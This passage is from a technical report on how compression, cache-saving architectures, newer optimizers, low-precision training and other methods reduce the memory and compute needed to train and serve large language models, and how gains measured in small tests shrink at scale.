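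On LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 with the normal 16-bit cache. With the method, it scored 50.06 at 3.5 bits per number and 49.44 at 2.5. With KIVI, an older method, it scored 50.16 at 5 bits, slightly above the score with the normal cache, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. In a second test, the model had to find a sentence hidden in texts of up to 104,000 tokens, and it did so as reliably with a cache a quarter of the normal size as with the full one.

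According to Kaitchup's newsletter article *TurboQuant*, both models in these tests were old and the comparison left out most newer compression methods. Results were less favourable in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, an independent test by the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. It covered four larger models, with 30 billion to more than 200 billion weights. On Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary 8-bit cache doubled capacity and handled bursts of requests 2.6 times as fast as a 16-bit one. TurboQuant saved more memory but was slower. According to a summary of the study on daily.dev, the 4-bit version was usable where memory was short, but the most aggressive versions lost up to 20 points on reasoning tasks.

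The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Google's researchers had not released their code when others first tried to reproduce the method, and *AnchorKV* (2026) notes that vLLM's developers had to depart from the published description to match its results. The tasks also differed. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so small errors have more chance to accumulate.

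A smaller cache takes less time to read, but the processor must convert the compressed numbers back before using them. *Read What Matters* (2026), which proposes a rival method to TurboQuant, measured one layer of a model on an Nvidia A10G processor with 8,192 tokens in the cache. TurboQuant reduced the cache from 16 to 4.2 mebibytes and the data read from memory from 17.7 to 7.3 mebibytes, but the step took three times as long, at 0.154 milliseconds instead of 0.051.

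Better software can remove most of this penalty. *UltraQuant* (2026) describes a 4-bit cache designed around the number formats that AMD's processors handle directly. On MiniMax-M2.5, a large mixture-of-experts model, it produced 1.38 times as many tokens per second as a 16-bit cache. An 8-bit cache was almost as fast, at 1.37 times, but the 4-bit cache had space for twice as much conversation. AMD finds TurboQuant most useful for agents that return to long conversations many times, because more of their caches stay in memory between turns.

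Compression can also fail without warning. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that even the 8-bit cache ruined the accuracy of reasoning models in the Qwen2 family until the researchers left the first layer uncompressed. The paper also describes a bug in vLLM's versions of TurboQuant and UltraQuant that made the model ignore part of the earlier text and give wrong answers with no error message. These problems are fixable, but a method with a good average score on one model may still fail on another.

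### Designs that keep a smaller cache

Developers can save more by designing the model to store less in the first place. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. In each, it keeps eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in every key and every value. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The model's 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every head had its own set. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier model, compresses the keys and values for all the heads into one short list. Patel and Singh put its cache at about a tenth of the size needed for separate sets, with comparable or better quality.

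*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model released in September, goes much further. Of the model's 40 layers, 38 can attend to all the preceding text. For each position, they use an entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value, and an index key of 128 numbers. The table shows how the design reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, starting from a hypothetical version in which every layer keeps its own 16-bit entries.

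| Design | Entries per token | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token | Cache for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 38 layers keeps its own entries | 38 | 1,280 | 48,640 | 48.6 GB |
| Groups of layers share entries, leaving four sets | 4 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 5.1 GB |
| Three of the four sets merge every two tokens into one entry | 2.5 | 1,280 | 3,200 | 3.2 GB |
| 4 bits per number, plus scaling factors | 2.5 | 356 | 890 | 0.89 GB |

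At Llama 3 70B's memory use per token, a million tokens would take 328 GB. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash reduces memory use 437-fold compared with the company's first model and fourfold compared with V4-Flash, which it replaces.

Sharing entries between layers saves capacity but not bandwidth, because each layer still has to read them. Sparse attention saves bandwidth, but the model must still store every entry because a later token might need it. In *DeepSeek-V4*, a small component called an indexer scores the stored entries against the current token, and the layer reads only the highest-scoring ones. V4.1-Flash reads 512 entries per layer. At a million tokens, its published settings imply that it reads about 180 MB of cache for each new token, mostly index keys, compared with 8.4 GB if every layer read all the entries available to it.

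Other designs put a fixed limit on what a layer stores. Every layer in V4.1-Flash also keeps detailed entries for the latest 128 tokens, which take up about 2.6 megabytes in total however long the text is. When a user returns to an old conversation, the system recreates these entries by reprocessing the last 128 tokens instead of keeping the entries on disk. The recreated entries are only approximate, but DeepSeek reports a negligible effect on answers. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size, at the risk of losing details from early in the text.

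V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion weights in its main network, is strong evidence that such a small cache can work in a large model. It is weaker evidence about how much compression reduces quality. Its base model scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a long-text test, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and was trained on better data, and either difference could have hidden a loss from compression. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but it has published the weights, so others can check the results.

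### Moving data to cheaper memory

A server also contains ordinary DRAM, which holds more data than HBM and is cheaper, but takes much longer to deliver data to the AI processor. Moving weights there usually makes a model too slow for conversation. Using DRAM works better when the system can determine in advance which data it will use, as with a memory design called Engram.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, which stores common phrases and facts in a table so that the network doesn't have to work them out each time. After a phrase such as "Princess of Wales", the software converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers and fetches those rows. The network then weights the result according to context, since a phrase can have more than one meaning. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can start fetching while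 the processor is still working on an earlier layer.

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and the other had 5.7 billion of its weights in an Engram table instead of in experts. The Engram model scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 55.9 on a set of reasoning tasks. The ordinary model scored 57.4 and 50.9. When the researchers switched the table off, the Engram model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, so the table mainly held facts.

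They then attached a table with 100 billion weights to two small dense models and kept it in ordinary memory. This reduced output speed by 1.9% for the model with 4 billion weights and 2.8% for the one with 8 billion. At one byte per weight, the table would otherwise have taken 100 GB of HBM. The speed test did not include a mixture-of-experts model, whose traffic between chips might compete with the lookups.

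V4.1-Flash uses Engram at a larger scale, with 196 billion weights in its tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) gives their size as 188.7 gibibytes (about 203 GB) and finds that lookups take 20% to 23% longer when the tables are in ordinary memory rather than the processor's own HBM. Fetching early can hide some or all of that delay. On a server with eight Rubin processors, moving the tables to ordinary memory would free about 9% of the HBM. That is useful, but much less than one would expect from a table of 100 billion weights attached to a small model.

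The tables still need DRAM, which is also scarce. Since HBM takes three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, moving 203 GB out of HBM would save about two-thirds of the silicon needed to store it. Servers could save more by sharing one copy of the tables, which *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping in pooled memory. DeepSeek keeps the tables in the processors' memory when generating attempts for reinforcement learning, partly because the servers' ordinary memory is already under pressure. The saving therefore applies more to serving users than to research.

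Systems can also move most of the cache to ordinary memory. The design in *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) keeps 0.5 GB of cache on the AI processor and 14.1 GB in ordinary memory when a DeepSeek-V4 model handles 32 conversations of 64,000 tokens each. In *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with compression on AMD's processors. Their software moves 4-bit caches to ordinary memory and back without altering the data, so the move adds no error beyond that from compression.

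### Reducing what training must hold

Training needs memory for more than the model's weights. It also stores a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction of the next adjustment, and two running averages per weight for Adam, the standard optimizer. At two bytes per number, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB for the weights, 14 GB for the gradients and 28 GB for Adam's averages. Intermediate results, called activations, bring the total to 60–80 GB, according to *Scaling Down Beats Scaling Up*.

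Adam uses its averages to set a separate step size for every weight. APOLLO, a newer optimizer, sets one step size for a whole group of weights, using a compressed copy of the gradients. According to the essay, APOLLO matched AdamW, a common version of Adam, and could train a 7-billion-weight model from scratch on one processor with 12 GB of memory. The weights alone would need 14 GB at two bytes each, so fitting the model in 12 GB must also require storing them in fewer bits. A Meta employee wrote the essay and describes some of his own group's research in it, so his enthusiasm for these methods is not independent evidence.

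Fitting a model into memory does not make training fast. Patel and Singh estimate that Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. A single processor would need almost 27 years to do this at an illustrative sustained speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Large developers gain less from an optimizer that needs less memory because they already spread the contents of memory over many chips. If a model with 1.6 trillion weights needs 16 bytes per weight for everything except activations, the total is 25.6 TB, but that is only 2.6 GB per chip when divided evenly over 10,000 chips. A smaller optimizer would still reduce traffic between chips and let a developer train on fewer of them, but it would do little to speed up a run already limited by arithmetic.

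DeepSeek provides the best large-scale evidence. It trained most of V4.1-Flash's weights with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of Adam's two, and used a similar method for the Engram tables. Training remained stable over 45 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek says the method used for the tables performed better than Adam. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5 also use Muon, so some leading developers already benefit from this memory saving.

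The memory used by activations is easier to reduce, but doing so takes more computation. According to the essay, discarding activations and recomputing them slows training by 20% to 30%, close to the 20% extra compute that Gholami and colleagues report. This is worthwhile when a run would otherwise not fit in the memory of the available chips. If the run already fits, recomputation uses more compute, which is what limits pre-training, to save memory that isn't the bottleneck.

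### Why headline savings overstate the gain

A compression factor usually describes only one part of memory and compares it with an uncompressed version. For example, the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, and the cache for one conversation of about 128,000 tokens takes up another 17.2 GB. Reducing the cache to 3.5 bits per number makes it 4.6 times smaller than at 16 bits, but the weights still take up 16 GB.

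| Bits per number in the cache | Weights and one conversation | Weights and ten conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33 GB | 188 GB |
| 8 | 25 GB | 102 GB |
| 3.5 | 20 GB | 54 GB |

With one conversation, total memory falls by a factor of only 1.7 because the weights stay the same size. With ten, it falls by a factor of 3.5. But many operators already use 8-bit caches. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, describes these as a standard option in vLLM. For operators who already use them, moving to 3.5 bits reduces total memory by a factor of 1.2 with one conversation and 1.9 with ten. Operators who can use the freed memory to serve more users may gain more in total output, provided that conversion does not slow the processor down.

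Compressing the cache also saves less memory as models improve. V4.1-Flash needs only 8.9 GB of cache for 100 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The main network's 552 billion weights would take up 276 GB at half a byte each, so eliminating the cache altogether would free just 3% of the total. With 3,000 such conversations, the cache would reach 267 GB and further compression would matter again.

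Companies with closed models rarely publish their cache designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this saving those companies have already made. DeepSeek's fourfold reduction from V4-Flash is therefore a better guide than its 437-fold reduction to what a leading developer might still gain. A company with an older design could gain more, but it would have to make most of these changes when it trains its next model. Compressing the cache to 4 bits is quicker because it works on existing models, and it roughly halves the memory that an 8-bit cache needs.

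## Experiments with training methods that need less computing

Compressing weights and caches frees memory, but does little for a pre-training run limited by how much arithmetic its chips can do. To train the same model on fewer chips, a developer needs a method that uses fewer operations or makes each one faster. Researchers test these methods by training otherwise identical models with different methods and comparing their loss, the average error in predicting text.

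### Reading a gain off two loss curves

A loss curve shows how a method's loss falls as compute grows. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between two methods' curves, expressed as a ratio. It equals the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs. The figures below are illustrative.

| Target loss | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
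|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7× |
| 2.40 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4× |
| 2.31 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2× |

The new method wins at every target, but its gain shrinks with scale.

Each point on a curve should come from a finished run. Towards the end of training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the loss drops as they do. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of different methods can cross several times during this phase. A comparison made halfway through training can therefore rank the methods incorrectly.

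The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Training in 4-bit numbers takes as many operations as training in 16-bit numbers, so a plot against FLOP shows no gain. The chip finishes each 4-bit operation sooner, but this advantage appears only if the axis measures time, energy or money.

### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary dense model, each layer has a large block of weights that processes every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) divides this block into many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

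Most comparisons give the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model more weights than the dense model. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, gave both the same number. They tested nearly 200 models with about 2 billion weights and more than 50 with about 7 billion. The best MoE at each size used about 20% of its weights for each token.

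Their results for the smaller size let us estimate a gain. With 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best MoE's loss was 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model's. A dense model with 1.8 times as much compute beat the MoE by 0.0049. The extra compute therefore lowered the dense model's loss by 0.0113, and the MoE achieved 57% of that improvement without it. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by a similar amount over this short range, the gain is 1.8^0.57, or about 1.4.

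That MoE processed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model because it used less compute per token. When the researchers trained both designs on the same text, repeating it several times for the MoE, the MoE still had the lower loss but did worse on tests of knowledge. At 7 billion weights, an MoE trained on fresh text beat a dense model with 1.9 times its compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks. With repeated text, its MMLU score fell from 32.9 to 24.6, about what guessing would achieve with four choices per question. The dense model scored 31.3.

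A very small test may not show the benefit of an MoE. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active weights did worse than dense ones when both were trained on 200 million tokens, the usual amount for that size, but better when both were trained on 4 billion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar reversal within a single run, where the MoE overtook a dense model with equal compute per token only after about 10,000 updates.

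Models that use only some of their weights for each token need more memory than dense models that perform as well. Li and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek model that used 2.5 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token and matched a dense model with 7 billion weights trained on the same amount of text. It did about 2.8 times less arithmetic per token but needed 2.3 times as much memory for its weights.

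Large developers have accepted this trade-off. Active weights make up about 3% of the total in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's model with a trillion weights. The share is about 4% in *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion weights, and 5% in *GLM-5* (2026), which has 744 billion. These shares are far below the 20% that Li and colleagues found best, because their test held total weights fixed, whereas a developer with plenty of memory can keep adding experts. A developer short of memory does better with fewer experts and more active weights, so an HBM shortage makes the sparsest designs less attractive, at least for serving users. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of five Rubin processors, not counting the memory needed to store conversations.

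MoE models are also harder to train with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares a dense model with 14 billion weights and an MoE with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active, on a server with eight processors. The MoE is faster, but its router tends to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts. The standard form of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, also does not work on it. Large developers have overcome such problems. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO to train its V4 models.

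### Training in 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Training mostly consists of multiplying matrices, and chips multiply numbers faster when each number is stored in fewer bits. Many developers have already moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report on Nvidia's 4-bit format, says that 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times as fast as 8-bit and needs half the memory.

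The format gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. Rounding causes more trouble in training than in a finished model because small errors accumulate over many updates. If a gradient of 0.3 always rounded to 0, the weight would never change. One remedy, stochastic rounding, rounds 0.3 up to 1 in 30% of cases and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is correct.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controlled test in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* They trained a dense model with 8 billion weights and an MoE with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens each, and compared them with 16-bit versions. With their best recipe, the final training loss was less than 1.2% above the 16-bit version's for the dense model and less than 0.81% above it for the MoE.

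The training recipe kept the last 15% of layers in 16-bit numbers. With every layer in 4 bits, training the 8-billion-weight model failed after 300 billion tokens, although a close variant had worked on small models in short runs. The ranking of the recipes also did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Short tests can therefore identify a recipe that fails badly, but they cannot show whether a promising one will keep working in a longer run.

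Those 16-bit layers reduce the speedup. If 85% of the arithmetic ran two to three times as fast as in 8-bit training, and the other 15% ran at half the 8-bit speed, the whole run would be 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

The higher loss offsets part of this gain. In the loss equation used earlier, with the constants Qin and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that training can remove is roughly proportional to compute^−0.17. If that part were a fifth of the total (an illustrative share), correcting a loss that is 0.8% too high would take about 26% more compute. The net gain over 8-bit training would then be only a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. This estimate may be slightly too low because it ignores the smaller drop in accuracy from 8-bit training.

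Nvidia has used the format to train much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. That took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 times the compute of Agrusa and colleagues' MoE run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to a model with 550 billion weights. These models show that long 4-bit runs can finish and produce capable models, but we can't tell from a finished model alone how much better it would have been in 16 bits. Nvidia sells the chips that use the format, and most of Agrusa's co-authors work there.

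Other developers have been more cautious. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit weights for V4's experts only after pre-training, and Kimi K3's developers also waited until the later stages of training. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit weights therefore saves memory now but would save arithmetic time only on future hardware, where DeepSeek thinks it could be a third more efficient.

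### Newer optimizers

AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the adjustment so that no single pattern of change dominates. SOAP rotates the gradients into coordinates where they are nearly independent, then applies Adam's rule there. Muon and SOAP are both designed to make more progress with each batch, the set of tokens the model processes before each weight update.

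Researchers have often claimed that new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. The best optimizer was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

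Those gains are measured in tokens rather than time. Wen and colleagues say that good software can keep the extra work per update below 10%, but 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1-fold gain. The overhead can be larger. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), each update of a model with 760 million weights took 15% longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 2.3 times as long with SOAP. SOAP also needed 4.5 times as much memory for its running records.

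Results from other tests differ on how large the gain is. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of up to twofold from Muon and another in which the savings shrank as models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon in its tests of small models. Wen and colleagues attribute that ranking largely to batch size, since those tests used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer and their own used at least 400,000.

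Muon's advantage is clearest with large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimizers in models of up to 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP. AdamW became less effective as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch. Larger batches let more chips work at once, so a run can finish sooner, but each token still takes the same number of operations.

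At equal batch size, Muon raised the average mathematics score of Khona and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model from 79.7 to 82.5 and left its coding score at 62.2. On the 72-billion-weight model, Muon with a doubled batch raised the coding average from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8. The researchers did not convert these differences into an equivalent amount of computing.

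Both optimizers need a whole matrix at once, which complicates training when software has split the matrix among many chips. SOAP had a more serious problem. Its standard version recovered from early instability in a model with 621 million weights but failed in one with 8 billion. Khona and colleagues fixed this by making SOAP recalculate its rotation from the current gradients at every update.

Muon has worked in the largest publicly reported training runs. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a modified version of Muon and reported no sudden jumps in the loss. DeepSeek used Muon for V4, citing faster learning and greater stability. However, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that Xiaomi trained with AdamW on 30 trillion and 48 trillion tokens, so large modern models do not yet require Muon.

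### Distillation

Ordinary pre-training shows a model only which token came next. In distillation, a stronger teacher model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student model learns to match those probabilities, so it gets more information from each piece of text.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation beats ordinary pre-training if a teacher already exists or will train many students. Even then, the advantage disappears above a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If a developer must train a teacher for only one student, ordinary pre-training uses the compute better.

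Distillation has no single compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on whether the teacher already exists and how many students it trains. Suppose a student needs 1 unit of compute with a teacher and 2 without, and training the teacher takes 10. If the teacher already exists, the gain is 2. If the developer has to train the teacher for one student, the total is 11 units instead of 2. With ten students, the totals are equal, before counting the compute used to run the teacher.

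Distillation is therefore best at producing cheaper versions of existing models. It is less useful to a developer trying to surpass all of them, though it can still combine abilities. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then distilled them into one student model. The student wrote text and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for it. This shows that distillation works in post-training for a model with 1.6 trillion weights, but not that it reduces the compute needed for pre-training.

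### Getting more from limited text

The methods that save the most text use the most compute. Where fresh text is available, Kim and colleagues' combination of larger models, repeated passes over the same text and ensembles therefore has a compute-equivalent gain far below 1.

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a student model one-eighth its size that kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. The student needs less computing to run, although the developer still has to train the ensemble. The approach may suit subjects with little text. When the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematics, their method was as effective as ordinary training with 17.5 times as much data.

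Pre-pretraining, the short warm-up on artificial patterns, needs much less computing. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that earlier studies had not explicitly compared its effect when text is scarce, when text is plentiful, and in the very long training that commercial models receive. Developers train small models for longer than is efficient because small models are cheaper to run. A saving measured with scarce text may not apply to training that long.

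Choosing better text can also reduce compute, and unlike repetition it does not require more passes.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different parts of a batch and exchange gradients for every update. This requires very fast links, which is one reason developers put so many chips in one place. DiLoCo, a method from Google, lets each group train its own copy of the model for many updates. The groups then combine their changes and continue from the combined model.

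*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary training on the same number of tokens, with more than 100 times less communication. For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is about 20 GB, which takes 16 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Reducing communication 100-fold would cut the average to 0.16 seconds per update.

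DiLoCo eases limits on power and location, because a developer that cannot get a gigawatt of power in one place could use two sites with half a gigawatt each. But the two sites still need about as many processors, and as much HBM and packaging, as one large site, because the total number of operations hardly changes. The test also stopped at 10 billion weights, well below the size of the models that most need several sites.

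### Alternatives to the transformer

In a standard transformer, attention makes the computation per token grow with the length of the text. Recurrent designs, like linear attention, avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. This saves little arithmetic on short texts but a great deal on long ones.

Designs that abandon full attention have not yet been shown to work well in large models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that three of the best known, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, have stayed below 15 billion weights, and that there is limited evidence that they handle long texts well.

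Hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers, have gone much further. Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models are hybrids. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. In its developers' tests at 5 to 15 billion weights, Kimi's type of linear attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points compared with an earlier type. These results show that linear attention is improving, but they do not measure the gain over a transformer.

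*Complex KDA* (2026) does make that comparison, in models of up to 1.7 billion weights. The advantage of recurrent and hybrid designs shrank when small models were trained on much more text than usual. Companies train commercial models this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than 670 for each active weight. The usual guideline for the best use of training compute is about 20. The paper's fitted equations do not clearly show the same decline, so the advantage may not keep shrinking in larger models.

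New architectures often save more in running a model than in training it. *KITE* (2026) proposes a way to enlarge a transformer without enlarging its KV cache. With about the same training compute, its model with 67 billion weights reached a loss of 1.5900, compared with 1.5921 for a conventional model with 63 billion. The larger model's estimated running cost was 31.6% lower. DeepSeek says V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor on a million tokens of text. Pre-training benefits less because it uses shorter texts (MiMo-V2.6 began with 32,000 tokens), but reinforcement learning on long tasks should benefit more.

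### Small recursive models and training without backpropagation

A recursive model applies the same small network to a problem many times, improving its answer at each pass. The examples that attracted attention in 2025 had only millions of weights and solved puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes after training on those kinds of puzzle. Such a model can beat a large general model at the task it was trained on, but this does not show that it could replace the general model.

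Recursion mainly saves memory. A network with 1 billion weights that runs 16 times on each token does about as much arithmetic as a network with 16 billion weights that runs once, but it stores one-sixteenth as many weights. If recursive models could match ordinary ones at language, they would ease the shortage of memory more than that of compute. None of the large open-weight models discussed here relies on this design.

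Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, works backwards through the layers after the model makes a prediction to find how each weight contributed to the error. Researchers have proposed replacements that use only forward passes or signals within each layer. These could avoid storing intermediate results and let layers train more independently.

Alternatives to backpropagation could save only a limited amount of arithmetic. Li and colleagues use the common estimate that a training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass. A method that learned as much per step from a single forward pass would therefore cut computation by at most a factor of 3. In practice, methods that estimate gradients from forward passes alone usually need many passes to do so reliably. All the large models described here use backpropagation, so they provide no evidence that an alternative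 can match a well-tuned baseline at scale.

### Why gains shrink on the way to large models

Controlled tests use much less compute than developers use to train the models they release. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming six operations per active weight per token. That is nearly 200 times as much as the largest optimizer test by Khona and colleagues and about 7,000 times as much as the largest by Wen and colleagues.

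| Method | What it saves | Gain in controlled tests | Size of those tests | Largest model here that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations | About 1.4× by loss | 2 billion weights | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
| 4-bit pre-training | Time per operation | Roughly 1.1–1.4× over 8-bit (estimated above) | 8 and 30 billion | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion |
| Muon | Operations | About 1.1×, before overhead | 1.2 billion | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |
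| Distillation | Operations, if a teacher exists | Depends on who pays for the teacher | No single test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion (post-training) |
| Ensembles and repeated text | Text | 5.17× in text; below 1× in compute | 200 million tokens | None |
| DiLoCo | Communication | Slightly lower loss for the same tokens | 4 and 10 billion | None |
| Hybrid attention | Operations and memory on long texts | Varies with text length | Up to 1.7 billion against a transformer | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion |

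The simplest reason for a gain to disappear is that the baseline was poorly tuned. Large developers already tune their existing method carefully, so they would not benefit from an improvement that came only from a better learning rate. Using the same settings for both methods does not make a test fair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, another optimizer, works best with about six times as much weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) as AdamW. A test that used the same weight decay for both would favour whichever optimizer that value suited.

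Public speed competitions are weaker tests for the same reason. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Such contests are open and easy to check, and this one made Muon known. But entrants optimize everything for one small model and one target, and a faster time may come from better code rather than a better way of learning. Another competition, AlgoPerf, covers several kinds of task. Wen and colleagues note that methods like SOAP were also faster than AdamW in AlgoPerf, which supports the finding that such methods are faster but doesn't show how much faster they would be in a model a thousand times larger.

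The gains from different methods also overlap. Suppose a new optimizer and better data each reduce compute by a factor of 1.3 when tested alone. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 1.69 if their effects were independent, but by less if both mainly helped the model learn the same rare patterns. In that case, a developer that already uses one of them would reduce compute by a factor of less than 1.3 by adding the other.

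Kimi K3 gives some idea of how much more efficiency a developer can gain after adopting the main methods. Kimi (2026) claims in its announcement that the model has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2, which already used a mixture of experts and a form of Muon. The figure combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better training and data recipes. If it is accurate and equivalent to a saving in compute, it equals about 7 months of growth at fivefold a year. It is the company's own estimate, and the announcement does not break it down by change.

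## Experiments that trace where past training gains came from

Moonshot AI's figure for Kimi K3 combines the effects of many changes. Two studies have tried to separate the effects of the past decade's changes by training small models with old and new methods. One focuses on model design and traces most of the gain to two changes. The other compares design with training data and finds that data mattered more.

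### Replacing one part at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that pre-training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT wanted to explain that gain. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of their paper, which changed some of the main numbers.

Researchers built a transformer with 3.6 million weights from modern parts and replaced one part at a time with an older alternative. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

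| Modern part | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied within each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
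| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their individual results suggested. The researchers built a second transformer with older versions of four parts. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern transformer's 7.9-fold gain was measured against an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

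Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing networks to cars. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Similarly, removing a part from a modern network may do more harm than not having it did in an older one.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are estimated. The measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. With the figures from individual runs, the changes appear to overlap much less in the first comparison and more in the second.

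### Two gains that grew with compute

Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the study did not test (2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens) raises the small-scale total to about 76×. The original estimate is still 290 times larger, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with compute.

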